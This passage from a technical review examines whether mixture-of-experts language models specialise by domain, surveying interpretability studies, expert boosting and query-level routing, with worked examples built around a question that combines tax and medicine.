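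It is less clear that the boosted experts specialise in the domain. The score measures an expert's influence on the loss within one domain and doesn't compare domains, so an expert that processes the important tokens in every subject would also rank high for mathematics. The main experiments don't include a control that boosts a random expert. The largest gain was in chemistry, where gpt-oss-120b rose from 50.2% to 79.2%. But an older method that boosts experts associated with reasoning, whatever the subject, brought the same model to 78.0%, so nearly all of the gain was possible without identifying chemistry experts.

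The detailed biology results also fit the paper's claim poorly. The unmodified gpt-oss-20b scored 76.4%. Boosting 20 experts raised this to 78.7%, but boosting 5, 10 or 50 lowered it to about 74%. When Do, Le and Tran multiplied the weights of the 20 supposed biology experts by 0.1, which should weaken them, the score was 77.0%, slightly higher than with no change. The experiments show that a small change in routing can greatly affect accuracy, which is a weaker claim than the one in the title.

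*SAE Interprets MoE* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has better evidence, from examining Qwen3-30B-A3B with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to express a model's internal state as a combination of a few features from a very large dictionary. Each feature tends to respond to one recognisable pattern, such as Java import statements. The researchers trained one autoencoder on the output of each of three layers, with about a million features per layer.

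The method makes use of the fact that an MoE layer adds up its experts' outputs. If uⱼ is the output of expert j, gⱼ is its routing weight, and wᵢ and bᵢ are the autoencoder's weights and bias for feature i, then the strength of an active feature is

aᵢ = bᵢ + Σⱼ gⱼ (wᵢ · uⱼ)

Each term in the sum is the exact contribution of one expert. Zhuo and colleagues averaged the positive contributions over 1.5 billion tokens and said that an expert "dominates" a feature if it supplies at least 20% of the total. An equal share among 128 experts would be 0.8%.

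Between 85% and 93% of the features in each layer had only one or two dominant experts. Contributions to features were much more concentrated than routing weights. In layer 30, the expert with the highest routing weight received 23% of the weight on average, while the largest contributor to a feature supplied 51% of its activation. An expert can therefore be active for a token but contribute very little to a given feature, which counts of expert use don't show.

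The researchers had GPT-5.5 describe samples of the experts' features. In layer 30, 86.7% of the descriptions for expert 50 concerned Java development, compared with 1.9% for features from the other experts. Expert 57 specialised in front-end web development (78.6% against 3.5%) and expert 1 in geometry (78.1% against 2.0%). GPT-5.5 then sorted all 128 experts into eleven broad domains. It put 28 in computing and 20 in mathematics and reasoning, but 36 in groups that aren't subjects, such as punctuation and document structure, language, or names and identifiers.

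Zhuo and colleagues also stress that the experts' sets of features hardly overlap. A typical pair of experts had a Jaccard similarity of 0.0001, and the average was about 0.0016. However, assigning features to experts at random would give an average of about 0.002, because there are so many features and each has so few dominant experts. The subject matter of the most similar pairs is more convincing evidence of specialisation. Of the 20 pairs with a similarity above 0.05, 19 consisted of experts from the same broad domain, compared with only 13% of all pairs.

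The detailed labels come from one layer of one model, and the researchers give percentages only for four experts with clear themes. The same language model described the features, named the experts and judged whether the features matched the themes. Not every expert had such a clear theme; Expert 72, for example, got the label "coding algorithms and musculoskeletal fitness".

### Several unrelated jobs for one expert

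Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde consider an expert like number 72 typical. They reason that text contains far more fine-grained topics and constructions, which they call micro-domains, than a layer has experts, so each expert has to handle many of them. An expert might handle related micro-domains, such as anatomy, diseases and medical procedures, which together make up a domain. Or it might handle unrelated ones, which they call superposed specialisation.

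Lasy and colleagues give a second reason, besides load balancing, to expect a single expert to hold unrelated skills. Two skills that a model needs at the same moment interfere with each other if they share the same neurons. Skills that rarely occur together can share neurons with little interference, so it may help to put spices and programming in the same expert and to keep closely related subjects apart. If this is right, interference should be more likely on a cross-domain input, because it brings together subjects that rarely occur together. Lasy and colleagues don't test this.

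Researchers tested how coherent the experts are by using sparse autoencoders to find the 20 features that best predict when the router will choose each expert. They then sorted all the features' descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning. An expert's 20 features would all fall into one cluster if it had a single coherent domain, and into about 16.6 clusters if the features were random. The average was 11.3 for gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 for OLMoE, in the deepest layer tested in each model. One expert responded to both "C/C++ preprocessor directives" and "spices and herbs", and another to "medical conditions" and "electronic components".

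The experts were more coherent than chance but far from specialising in a single domain. Expecting all of an expert's features to fall in one cluster is a fairly strict standard, however. With 50 clusters for all of language, a Java expert's features could be spread over several, such as one for import statements and another for error messages.

In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) describe experts as specialists in fine-grained tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a language for typesetting mathematics. Such an expert may work in only one domain without covering much of it. In tests on 12 models and 58 concepts, they also found that single neurons inside MoE experts tend to track one concept more cleanly than neurons in dense networks do.

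Herbst and colleagues tested such descriptions by having a language model use each one to predict whether the expert would be active. Most scored above 0.8 on the F1 scale, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. When Lasy and colleagues tested descriptions made by the same method, the averages were only 0.38 for gpt-oss-20b and 0.31 for OLMoE. The two tests differ greatly in their share of positive examples. In the first, half were positive, so a program that always answered "active" would score 0.67. In the second, 15% were positive, and the same program would score 0.26. Lasy and colleagues' own descriptions, which list many micro-domains per expert, reached 0.49 and 0.60, which still leaves much of the routing unexplained.

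In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied the individual neurons inside experts, each of which contains hundreds of neurons or more. They measured a neuron's importance for a domain by how strongly it fires, how much weight the router gives its expert and how much it can change the layer's output. For each of five domains (chat, mathematics, medicine, code and Chinese), they selected the most important 6.25% of neurons in each layer, then compared the selections.

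Two samples from the same domain shared 58–74% of these neurons, depending on the model, while samples from different domains shared 15–24%. Random selections would share about 6%. Repeated use of the same experts explains only part of the overlap within a domain. When the researchers drew neurons at random but kept the number selected in each expert fixed, the expected overlap within a domain was 22 to 40 percentage points lower than the measured overlap. Medical and mathematical text may therefore pass through the same expert but rely largely on different neurons inside it.

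However, the experts do differ by domain. For a given domain, 13–23% of the experts in a layer held, on average, 66–83% of the neurons that were important only for that domain. Routers also sent these experts a larger share of tokens from their own domain than from others. The difference was 26 percentage points in Qwen3-30B-A3B but under 4 in the older Qwen1.5-MoE.

The format of the text also mattered. With the subject or language held constant, multiple-choice questions and free-form text shared only 35% of their important neurons on average, while two samples in the same format shared more than 60%. The domains in these measurements therefore partly reflect prompt format, so a test that uses only multiple-choice questions, like that of Wang, Xu and colleagues, will probably make different subjects look more alike than they are in ordinary use.

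### Which disagreements are real

Three of the studies examined Qwen3-30B-A3B, and their headline results could hardly look more different.

| Study | What it measured | Result for Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues (committee) | Experts with the most routing weight at the end of a question | Similarity of 0.87 between domains |
| Zhou and colleagues | Neurons important for only one domain | On average, 16% of experts hold 83% of a domain's exclusive neurons |
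| Zhuo and colleagues | Features that each expert dominates | Similarity of 0.0001 between typical experts |

These results are compatible because they measure different things. A few experts can take most of the weight at the end of every question, where the model has to produce an answer in a fixed format, while other experts do specialised work on earlier tokens. An expert that is active in every domain can still use different neurons for each one. The first row gives the overlap between domains in the experts they use, while the last gives the overlap between experts in the features they produce. Whether experts specialise therefore depends on whether the unit is the expert, the neuron or the feature, and on which tokens are examined.

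The findings of Zhuo and colleagues and Lasy and colleagues are harder to reconcile. Both used sparse autoencoders to examine whether a single expert's work has a common theme. Zhuo and colleagues found a few themes in most experts, often from one subfield, whereas Lasy and colleagues found many unrelated ones. However, Zhuo and colleagues measured what an expert adds to the output, while Lasy and colleagues measured what makes the router choose it. The router could choose an expert for many kinds of tokens even if that expert contributes strongly only to Java features.

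The models themselves may also differ. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 experts per layer, OLMoE has 64 and gpt-oss-20b has 32. Qwen3's builders also balanced the load across experts over large batches, while OLMoE's builders used small ones. More experts and larger batches should both favour coherent specialists. Neither group has applied its method to the other's models, which would help show whether the models differ.

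A second disagreement is about whether a model can handle a domain using only the experts that specialise in it. Lasy and colleagues point out that an expert that often activates on Spanish text may still activate mostly on other things. They also mention a study that removed half of a model's experts and kept most of its ability to write code. Removing experts is a more demanding test than counting activations, because it shows whether the remaining ones are enough. When Wang, Bhagia and Min kept only the 25% of experts most relevant to each subject in a standard MoE model, accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points. So in that model, at least, the ability to handle a subject was spread over far more experts than a list of the most active ones would suggest.

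This counts against the premise of narrow specialists, but it doesn't guarantee success on cross-domain inputs. In an ordinary MoE model, no small group of experts handles only medicine. The pharmacist's question about sales tax on a glucose monitor would pass through layer after layer of experts, each trained on many kinds of text, rather than from one self-contained specialist to another.

### EMO, a model trained to have domain experts

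Wang, Bhagia and Min designed EMO so that small groups of its experts could work on their own. Someone who only needs mathematics could then load a fraction of the model. One way to do this is to label the training data by domain and train a specialist for each label, as in FlexOlmo. But labels are hard to obtain for a trillion tokens, and they fix the domains in advance. EMO instead uses the boundaries between documents, on the assumption that each document mostly keeps to one domain.

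The model has 127 routed experts in each layer and one shared expert that processes every token. Eight experts are active per token. During training, each layer processes a document as follows:

1. The router computes its usual probabilities over the 127 experts for every token.
2. It averages these probabilities over the whole document and keeps the d experts with the highest averages. These form the document's pool.
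3. For each token, it sets the probabilities of all experts outside the pool to zero and rescales the rest to sum to one.
4. Each token then goes to its highest-scoring experts within the pool.

Each document has a pool of d experts that its tokens can use. If d equals the number of experts active per token, all tokens in the document use the same experts. If d is 127, the model is an ordinary mixture-of-experts model. Different documents can have different pools, and nobody decides what each pool is for.

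The usual load-balancing loss conflicts with keeping each document's tokens within a pool of experts. When the loss is computed over a few documents, it pushes their tokens towards all the experts, and the researchers found that training became unstable. They therefore computed the balance over documents from all the processors at once. Many documents with different pools can together use the experts evenly, even though each document uses only some of them, as the batch with four domains did in the example with eight experts.

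In trial runs with the pool size d fixed at 32, the model scored 36.6% on MMLU with 32 experts available but only 33.6% with all 128. When the researchers instead drew d at random for each document, from 8 up to the full number of routed experts, the scores rose to 37.0% with 32 experts and 38.1% with all of them.

The final model has 14 billion parameters, of which 1 billion are active per token, and the researchers trained it on a trillion tokens alongside a standard MoE with the same architecture. With all experts available, the two were close. EMO scored 42.8% on MMLU against 42.4%, but it was slightly behind on the other four sets of tests, by up to 1.9 points. The difference appeared when the researchers kept only the most relevant experts for each subject in MMLU and MMLU-Pro:

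| Experts kept | Loss of accuracy, EMO | Loss of accuracy, standard MoE |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | about 1 point | about 10 points |
| 12.5% | about 3 points | about 15 points |

A handful of examples from a subject was enough to choose the experts. A more sophisticated method helped the standard model somewhat, but its accuracy still fell sharply as the subsets shrank. The specialisation therefore has to come from training, because no selection method can find a compact group of mathematics experts in a model that doesn't have one. Introducing the pools only in a final training phase of 50 billion tokens produced some of the effect. A 32-expert subset of that model scored 38.8% on MMLU, compared with 41.4% for the model that used pools from the start.

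The groups also look like domains. Clustering tokens by how the router treats them produced grammatical clusters in the standard model, such as prepositions and definite articles, and topical clusters in EMO, such as health and wellness, news reporting, and US politics. The two models had the same architecture and training data but were trained with different routing rules. This suggests that the disagreement over what experts specialise in comes partly from differences in how models are trained.

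### Documents that mix domains

EMO's central assumption is that a document has one domain, but a document about the tax treatment of medical devices has two. Which experts its tokens can use depends on the size of the pool. Suppose 90% of the tokens are about tax and spread their probability evenly over 16 experts, while the other 10% are about medicine and spread theirs evenly over 16 others. Averaged over the document, each tax expert gets 5.6% and each medical expert 0.6%. If the pool has 16 or fewer places, tax experts fill them all, and the medical tokens can use only those and the shared expert. A pool of 32 or more has room for both groups.

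Because training draws the pool size at random between 8 and 127, the pool would contain none of the medical experts about 8% of the time and all of them 80% of the time. Real routing is much less tidy, but the example suggests that random pool sizes, which the researchers introduced for another reason, also protect the minor domain in a mixed document. Such documents might even be useful, since they put experts from two domains into one pool and train them to work on the same text. It is unknown whether the training data contains enough of them to make a difference.

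After training, the pools no longer apply, and the complete model can send any token to any expert. But an operator who keeps only the 32 experts most relevant to tax law removes most of the medical ones, so the smaller model has a coverage gap on the pharmacist's question that the complete model doesn't have. Choosing the subset using examples that combine tax and medicine might avoid this, and a few examples would be enough.

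Wang, Bhagia and Min's experiments don't test questions that span several subjects. They choose experts for one subject at a time and test them on questions from that subject. The nearest thing to a mixture is the "other" category of MMLU and MMLU-Pro, a catch-all for questions that fit nowhere else, which they leave out of their averages. In an earlier version trained on 130 billion tokens, subsets of 32 and 8 experts did worse on this category than models of the same size trained from scratch, but matched or beat those models on ordinary subjects. Wang and colleagues regard this as a natural property of modular models, and it does suggest that a small subset loses breadth by specialising. But the category is a mix of separate questions, so it doesn't test whether 32 experts could answer one question that needs two subjects at once.

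## How token-by-token routing treats an input that mixes domains

An ordinary MoE model routes each token separately in each layer, so it doesn't need to classify the pharmacist's whole question as tax or medicine. The choice of experts for "tax" doesn't restrict the choice for "glucose" a few words later.

### Two tokens and four experts

Suppose the question is "Does sales tax apply to a glucose monitor?" and each token uses two of a layer's four experts. Suppose also that expert 1 mostly handles legal and financial terms, expert 2 medical terms, expert 3 common nouns and expert 4 numbers. Real experts seldom specialize this clearly. Lasy and colleagues found that most were not used much more for any one source of text than for others.

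Suppose the router gives the experts these scores:

| Token | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "tax" | 2.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| "glucose" | 0.4 | 2.2 | 0.8 | −1.0 |

For "tax", the router keeps experts 1 and 3. It then applies softmax to their two scores, using the formula in *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026). Expert 1 gets a weight of e^2.0 / (e^2.0 + e^1.0) = 0.73, and expert 3 gets the remaining 0.27. For "glucose", the router keeps experts 2 and 3, with weights of 0.80 and 0.20.

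Real hidden states contain thousands of numbers, but let two be enough here, the first for information about tax and the second for information about medicine. If expert 1 outputs (4, 0) for "tax" and expert 3 outputs (1, 0), the weighted sum is

0.73 × (4, 0) + 0.27 × (1, 0) = (3.2, 0)

If expert 2 outputs (0, 5) for "glucose" and expert 3 outputs (0, 1), the sum is

0.80 × (0, 5) + 0.20 × (0, 1) = (0, 4.2)

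Expert 3 processed "tax" and "glucose" separately, so after this step the tokens still carry no information about each other's subjects. It may also have used largely different neurons for each token, as Zhou and colleagues found in real experts shared by two domains.

### How attention brings the subjects together

The exchange happens in the attention step, which comes before the experts in every layer. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick describe a layer in two lines, which with experts in the second step become

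H = X + Attention(LN(X))

Y = H + MoE(LN(H))

X holds the hidden states of all the tokens, and LN is a rescaling step. Attention gives each token a weighted average of information from itself and earlier tokens. All tokens pass through the same attention weights, whichever experts processed them in the previous layer.

This example ignores the other words, the rescaling and the matrices that transform the states, and assumes that attention in the next layer gives "glucose" a weight of 0.3 on "tax" and 0.7 on itself. Attention then adds 0.3 × (3.2, 0) + 0.7 × (0, 4.2) = (0.96, 2.94) to the state of "glucose", which changes from (0, 4.2) to (0.96, 7.14). The state now includes output from an expert that never processed the token. Attention also affects which expert receives the token next. If a tax expert's score in the new layer equals the first number in the state, attention has raised that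 score from 0 to 0.96.

In a model that writes from left to right, each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. "Tax" comes before "glucose", so it receives no information about the monitor. The question mark and every word of the answer come after both words and can draw on both.

A token-level router applies the weighted sum repeatedly, and a single application of the formula can't replace this. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 48 layers and uses 8 experts per token in each. For a nine-token question, its routers select an expert 3,456 times before the model generates any output, whereas a query-level router would select once.

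Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick confirmed that context changes the routing. They put the word "apple" into an everyday text and a text about code, and recorded which experts gpt-oss-20b used for it. The experts were largely the same in the first layer but overlapped less in later ones. A six-token sentence placed in everyday and medical contexts gave a similar result. In an earlier model, OpenMoE, routing hardly depended on context, which they attribute to insufficient training.

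Each token still gets a fixed number of experts, however many subjects it touches. *Routing-Free Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) criticises standard routers for this and for making experts compete. If three experts score 2.0, 1.9 and 1.8 and the model keeps two, the third contributes nothing despite being almost as suitable. When a model selects eight experts per token and chooses again in every layer, these limits probably matter little for most words.

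The same reasoning applies to adapters. *MoLoRA* (2026) gives the example of a request for Python code that solves a differential equation, where a system with one adapter per request can't use both the maths adapter and the code adapter. In the test from *Learning to Select, Not Relearn* that put a maths problem and a reading question in each prompt, the token-level router scored 59.0% on the maths and 73.0% on the reading, while the router that chose one adapter per prompt scored 61.6% and 63.9%. Neither router had trained on mixed prompts. When each prompt belonged to one domain, the prompt-level router was slightly ahead, averaging 72.8% against 72.1%.

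### The same problem as text and as an image

A router may not select the right experts even when it can. Xu, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Seeing but Not Thinking* with inputs that combine a subject, such as mathematics, with an unusual form. They gave models the same problems as text and as pictures of that text in three styles. Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B solved 92.8% of 500 mathematics problems as text, 89.0% as pictures in a printed font, 88.2% in a handwriting font, and 87.4% in the handwriting font on a faint grid.

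Misreading explains only part of the drop. Depending on the style, the model missed 22 to 29 problems that it had solved as text, and GPT-5.2 classified about 70% of these failures as reasoning errors. That share amounts to only 15 to 20 problems per style, and it depends on a language model's classifications.

Xu and colleagues also checked whether the model represents the content of pictures and text differently. They showed it a picture of a digit followed by the rest of a sum in text, such as a picture of a 3 and then "+ 2 =". They then subtracted the vector for a typed 3 from the picture's hidden states and added the vector for another digit. In layers 8 to 42, the answer changed to match the new digit more than 90% of the time. Pictures and text therefore share a representation in the middle of the network, at least for single digits. The researchers looked to routing for another explanation.

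To find the experts for a domain, they computed for each expert

Δ = (share of domain tokens that use the expert) − (share of general tokens that use it)

An expert that processes 45% of the tokens in maths problems and 10% of those in general text has Δ = 0.35. The researchers counted every expert with a Δ above 0.3 as a domain expert. For the boosting experiments described below, they needed only 20 example problems, and the model didn't have to solve them. Most of the maths experts were in the middle layers, while experts used more for pictures than for text were mostly in the first and last layers.

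They then compared expert use for the two versions of each problem with the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

JSD(P, Q) = H(M) − ½ [H(P) + H(Q)]

where P and Q are the shares of use that each expert gets for the text and the picture, M is their average and H is entropy. In bits, it is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the two versions have no expert in common. If the text uses experts 1 and 2 equally and the picture uses experts 2 and 3 equally, it is 1.5 − 1 = 0.5.

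In the first and last layers, routing for all three picture styles diverged from routing for text by nearly the same amount. In the middle layers, it diverged more for the styles with lower accuracy. Xu and colleagues propose that pictures distract the router from the experts needed for reasoning, which this report calls misrouting. The evidence so far is indirect. The divergence shows that the mix of experts changed, but it doesn't show that the maths experts lost tokens, and the link with accuracy is based on three styles.

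The more direct test was to raise the domain experts' scores. The researchers added λ times the standard deviation of all the scores in the layer to each one, usually with λ = 0.5. In the invented example, this would raise expert 1's score for "glucose" from 0.4 to about 0.97, enough to displace expert 3. Expert 2's score for "tax" would rise from 0.1 to about 0.57, which isn't enough. The method therefore mostly helps experts that were already close to being selected.

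The table shows average accuracy on six sets of picture problems. Three sets contain mathematics, chemistry and physics problems rendered as images from text, and the other three contain real diagrams or scenes.

| Model | Unchanged | Domain experts raised | Random experts raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-VL-16B-A3B | 28.7% | 31.0% | 27.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 59.2% | 60.7% | 56.3% |
| Llama4-Scout-109B-A17B | 47.9% | 49.1% | 47.1% |

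The random control makes this better evidence than most experiments of the kind, because it shows that the choice of experts mattered. The largest gain was 3.2 points, for Kimi-VL on geometry and function graphs. But the effect is small compared with the problem. On the rendered mathematics problems, Qwen3-VL rose from 88.2% to 89.4%, closing about a quarter of the gap to its score on text. Forcing the domain experts to the top of the ranking lowered the average for two of the three models.

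The experts also had to match the task closely. When the researchers chose them using grade-school arithmetic instead of the text of the geometry problems, Qwen3-VL's gain on geometry shrank from 1.9 points to 0.3, and Llama4-Scout lost a point.

All of these tests used pictures. Do, Le and Tran had already raised accuracy on ordinary text questions by boosting experts, so the method might help with any type of input. If so, the gains would be poor evidence that pictures distract the router.

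### The same problem in another language

In *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*, Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2025) made the comparison that would settle this, though for languages. They found and boosted experts in the same way, but tested the boost on both the unusual form (other languages) and the usual one (English).

They first gave four MoE models the same passages in English and 12 other languages, averaged the routing weights over each passage, and compared each language with English. They again used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, adjusted to account for routers concentrating their weights more in later layers. Divergence was high in the first and last layers and low in the middle. This pattern was clearest in Qwen3-30B-A3B. OLMoE, which was trained almost entirely on English, showed it only for languages it handles tolerably, such as French and Chinese.

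The better a model performed at reading a language, the closer its middle-layer routing for that language was to its routing for English. In OLMoE, the correlation between reading accuracy and divergence from English routing was between −0.80 and −0.95 throughout the middle layers, but in gpt-oss-20b it was only −0.40 to −0.60. For Bambara, a West African language in which the models perform very poorly, divergence stayed high in every layer.

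Bandarkar and colleagues then used English text to find the middle-layer experts for mathematics and medicine, and raised those experts' routing scores while the models answered questions in other languages. The maths test had 250 problems in each of ten languages, and the medical test had 420 questions in each of 13.

| Model | Mathematics, other languages | Medicine, other languages |
|---|---|---|
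| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 76.4% → 78.0% | 68.2% → 69.1% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 57.5% → 58.9% | 57.8% → 58.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 68.9% → 71.5% | 63.8% → 64.5% |

Boosting between 2 and 23 experts was enough to produce these gains. Results for individual languages varied much more than the averages. In mathematics, gpt-oss-20b gained 9.6 points in Swahili, while Qwen3 lost 4.4 in Thai. The researchers tuned the threshold and the strength of the boost for each model, which may have inflated the averages slightly. Boosting experts in layers just outside the middle range made the models worse.

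In English, the same boost lowered maths accuracy in all three models, by 0.4 to 2.4 points, and changed medical accuracy by less than a point in either direction. The boost therefore helps when the form of the input has shifted the routing away from the pattern for English, rather than improving maths in general. However, two of the models already scored about 90% or more on the English maths problems, so they had less room to improve.

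Chen and colleagues tested the role of different layers in Qwen3-30B-A3B by disabling experts that mostly served a single language. When they disabled the Swahili experts in the early layers, the model's score on maths problems in Swahili fell from 54.8% to 6.8%, and it often misunderstood the question. Disabling a language's experts in the middle layers lowered scores by less than one point on average. When they disabled experts in the late layers, the model often still found the answer but wrote it in the wrong language. The share of French questions answered in French fell from 88% to under 4%.

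### When both domains are subjects

The pictures and the translated problems each combine a form with a subject, and different parts of the network handle the two. Experts for pictures and for particular languages are mostly in the outer layers, and experts for mathematics are mostly in the middle. Bandarkar and colleagues found no expert that specialised in both a foreign language and a subject. However, only 22 of the 3,584 experts in Qwen3's middle layers specialised in maths, so an overlap was unlikely anyway. When they compared medical and mathematical text with general text, routing differed most in the middle layers.

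Tax and medicine would therefore probably both need experts in the middle layers, where they could compete for the same eight places on a word like "exempt". That would make two subjects harder to combine than a subject and a form. But the pharmacist writes in plain English, for which the routing works best, so the drift that affects pictures and Swahili may not occur. The two subjects may also need some of the same experts. *Routes of Reasoning* (2026) reports that experts associated with a type of reasoning step, such as reflection, on one dataset tend to be active for the same type of step on another. The studies of images and languages show that a router can pass over useful experts, but they are weak evidence of how often this happens when a question needs two subjects.

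Literature searches found no study that records which experts an MoE model uses when a single question requires knowledge of two subjects. The closest measurements are for questions that mix two languages. *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (Park, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) used factual questions that mixed English with one of nine other languages. Some questions kept English grammar and inserted foreign words, such as "Who wrote" followed by the Korean title of *Pride and Prejudice*. Others kept the other language's grammar and inserted English words.

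Park and colleagues counted how often three MoE models used each expert for each version of a question. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, expert use on mixed questions with English grammar had a cosine similarity of 0.92 with the all-English version and 0.91 with the all-foreign one, where 1 means identical proportions. With foreign grammar, the values were 0.88 and 0.94. Expert use on mixed questions was therefore close to that for both languages, but closer to that for the language that supplied the grammar. Some of this difference may come from each language's share of the tokens, because English made up 59% of the tokens in mixed questions with English grammar and 40% in those with foreign grammar.

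Mixing languages also made the answers worse. Ten models averaged 14.8 out of 100 for word overlap with the correct answer on the English questions, 11.3 on mixed ones with English grammar and 8.7 on mixed ones with foreign grammar. But dense models, which have no routers, lost accuracy too, so misrouting can't be the whole explanation.

Other studies look at text that moves from one subject to another. *Stepped MoE* (2026) describes a model that chooses experts for one segment of text at a time. In a few examples, it switched experts when the topic changed and went back to similar experts when the conversation returned to the old topic. *Affinity Is Not Enough* (2026) describes small models trained on artificial sequences that switch domain halfway through. Well after the switch, one version of the router gave all its weight to the expert for the new domain. Both cases resemble a mixed workload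 within one text, since neither domain depends on the other.

Finer routing also needs enough context to identify the domain. *MoLGE* (2026) describes a speech recogniser with experts for groups of languages. When the router chose experts once per sentence, its choice matched the main language 78% and 70% of the time on two collections of mixed-language recordings, which leaves the second language without its own experts. Choosing again for every 25 milliseconds of sound didn't solve this. The choices followed no clear language pattern, probably because such a short sound rarely identifies a language. A word like "monitor" is nearly as ambiguous by itself, but in a language model, attention has already added information from other words, such as "glucose", before the router scores it.

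Park and colleagues' method would also work for subject areas. A researcher could record which experts the model uses for a tax question, a medical question and a question that combines the two, then boost the tax experts, the medical experts or both. If the boost raised accuracy on the combined questions but not on the separate ones, misrouting would account for part of the composition gap.

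## Sending a whole query to one specialist model

A token-level router chooses again for every token in every layer. When the specialists are separate models, or adapters that the system loads one at a time, the router usually chooses once, before any specialist has processed the query. The pharmacist's question about sales tax on a glucose monitor then goes to either the tax model or the medical model, and that model has to answer all of it.

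### How the router chooses

A query-level router typically works in three steps:

1. A small language model turns the query into an embedding, a list of numbers that places queries with similar meanings close together.
2. The router uses the embedding to predict either the query's domain or each model's chance of answering correctly.
3. It sends the query to the model with the best score.

*RouterArena* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested one router that sorts each request into a preset domain category and picks the model with the highest score. In other systems, a language model reads the query and names a suitable specialist. Shi and colleagues used this approach as a baseline for FlexOlmo. A preset list of domains rarely has an entry for a combination of them. The test questions in RouterArena cover 44 categories, which would make 946 pairs. The categories are based on the Dewey system,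 which libraries use to give each book one place on the shelves.

Other routers predict each model's chance of success without naming a domain. A nearest-neighbour router finds the past queries whose embeddings are closest to the new one and picks the model that did best on them. Varshney, Surla and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Router*, replace the embedding with the internal state of an open-weight model that has read the query but hasn't started to answer. A small network uses this state to estimate every candidate's chance of success, even for closed models whose own internal states are inaccessible. The router then gives each model the score

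s = λp − (1 − λ)c

where p is the estimated chance of success, c is the cost on a scale from 0 to 1, and λ sets the importance of accuracy relative to cost. Suppose λ = 0.8. A tax specialist with p = 0.7 and c = 0.2 scores 0.52, while a large generalist with p = 0.8 and c = 0.9 scores 0.46, so the specialist gets the query. With λ = 1, the generalist would get it.

A router of this kind can handle a cross-domain query sensibly without recognising it as one if its training data contains similar queries and shows which model tends to answer them.

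### The ceiling on a single choice

Researchers compare routers with an oracle, an imaginary router that knows in advance which models will answer each query correctly and picks one of them if there is one. If c_k(q) is 1 when model k answers query q correctly and 0 otherwise, the oracle's accuracy over N queries is

A = (1/N) Σ_q max_k c_k(q)

The maximum selects one model's complete answer. It never joins the tax half of one answer to the medical half of another.

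Suppose the tax specialist answers 90% of tax questions and 30% of medical ones correctly, while the medical specialist answers 80% of medical questions and 20% of tax ones correctly. If errors on the two parts are independent, the tax specialist gets 27% of questions with both a tax and a medical part right, and the medical specialist gets 16%. An oracle that always picks the best specialist for each question can't exceed 43%, even if the two never succeed on the same question. A system that used each specialist for its own part would reach 72%. The composition gap is therefore at least 29 percentage points, even with no misrouting.

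The gap is larger when the specialists are narrower. If the tax specialist could answer 70% of medical questions, it would get 63% of the combined ones right by itself, and sending it the whole query would do much less harm.

On ordinary questions, choosing the right model for each query could raise accuracy substantially. Varshney and colleagues tested a pool of 11 frontier systems and found that the best one answered 65.4% of the questions correctly. The oracle score, which counts a question as correct if any system in the pool answers it correctly, was 89.3%. Their router scored 10.9 points above the best system, a little under half of the possible gain. Oracle scores somewhat overstate the possible gain, though, because they count lucky guesses. If 20 models guessed independently on a question with four options, at least one would be right 99.7% of the time.

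### How much of the gain comes from recognising the domain

In *LLMRouterBench*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected results from 33 models on 21 datasets and compared ten routing methods. In a pool of 20 small models, each with about seven billion parameters, none was best at everything. Intern-S1-mini or Qwen3-8B often led on mathematics, and Qwen-Coder or Fin-R1 often led on code, even though Fin-R1's developers trained it for finance. A specialist's label therefore isn't always a good guide to what it does well.

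The best routers were about as accurate as a lookup table that sends every question in a dataset to the model with the best score on that dataset. Li and colleagues infer that much of the gain from routing may come from telling broad domains apart, such as mathematics and code. One of the leading methods groups queries into clusters without training a neural network. Changing the embedding model made no significant difference. In a separate pool of flagship models, several routers, including the commercial OpenRouter, did no better than always using the best single model.

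Recognising the domain helps less when only a few models can answer correctly. For 410 test queries (11.9% of the total), at most three of the 20 small models were right. Two of the best routers answered 24.6% and 23.2% of these queries correctly. Choosing a model at random would have scored at most 15%, so the routers helped, but not much. If few models are competent in both medicine and tax, the pharmacist's question would probably fall into this group.

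In *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, Lee (August 2026) measured more directly how much coarse recognition contributes. Fourteen models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, answered 294 questions of seven types, such as mathematics, coding and tool calls, in Korean, English and Hindi. When Lee repeated the whole test with identical settings, 5.37% of the scores changed, so an advantage of a point or two can be noise.

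Lee counted an answer as correct only if it was right both times. By this rule, the best single model failed on 29 questions that at least one other model answered correctly. A fixed table with one model for each task type recovered 21 of them, and separate entries for each language recovered 2 more. That leaves 6 questions, or 2% of all questions, for a router that examines each query individually.

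The table would probably do worse on new questions, because Lee chose its entries using the same 294 questions. Each task type also came from a single source, so the table may partly match models to a dataset's format. But the result agrees with Li and colleagues' result and with a comparison of 21 routing methods that Lee cites. There, the top five methods were within 0.22 points of each other on average, and the best still trailed the oracle by 10 to 30 points.

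All of this evidence comes from mixed workloads, where a table can have a suitable row for every question. If a table has one row for tax and another for medicine, neither is an obvious match for the pharmacist's question.

### Similar models and unstable choices

In *When is Routing Meaningful?* (July 2026), Huot, Kaisers and Lapata propose two conditions for meaningful routing that accuracy doesn't capture. The models in the pool must behave differently from one another, and rewording a query must not change the router's choice.

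For the first condition, they compare the models' patterns of right and wrong answers. They group models that differ by less than a threshold h, calculate the entropy H(h) of the groups, and add this up over all thresholds:

D = ∫ H(h) dh

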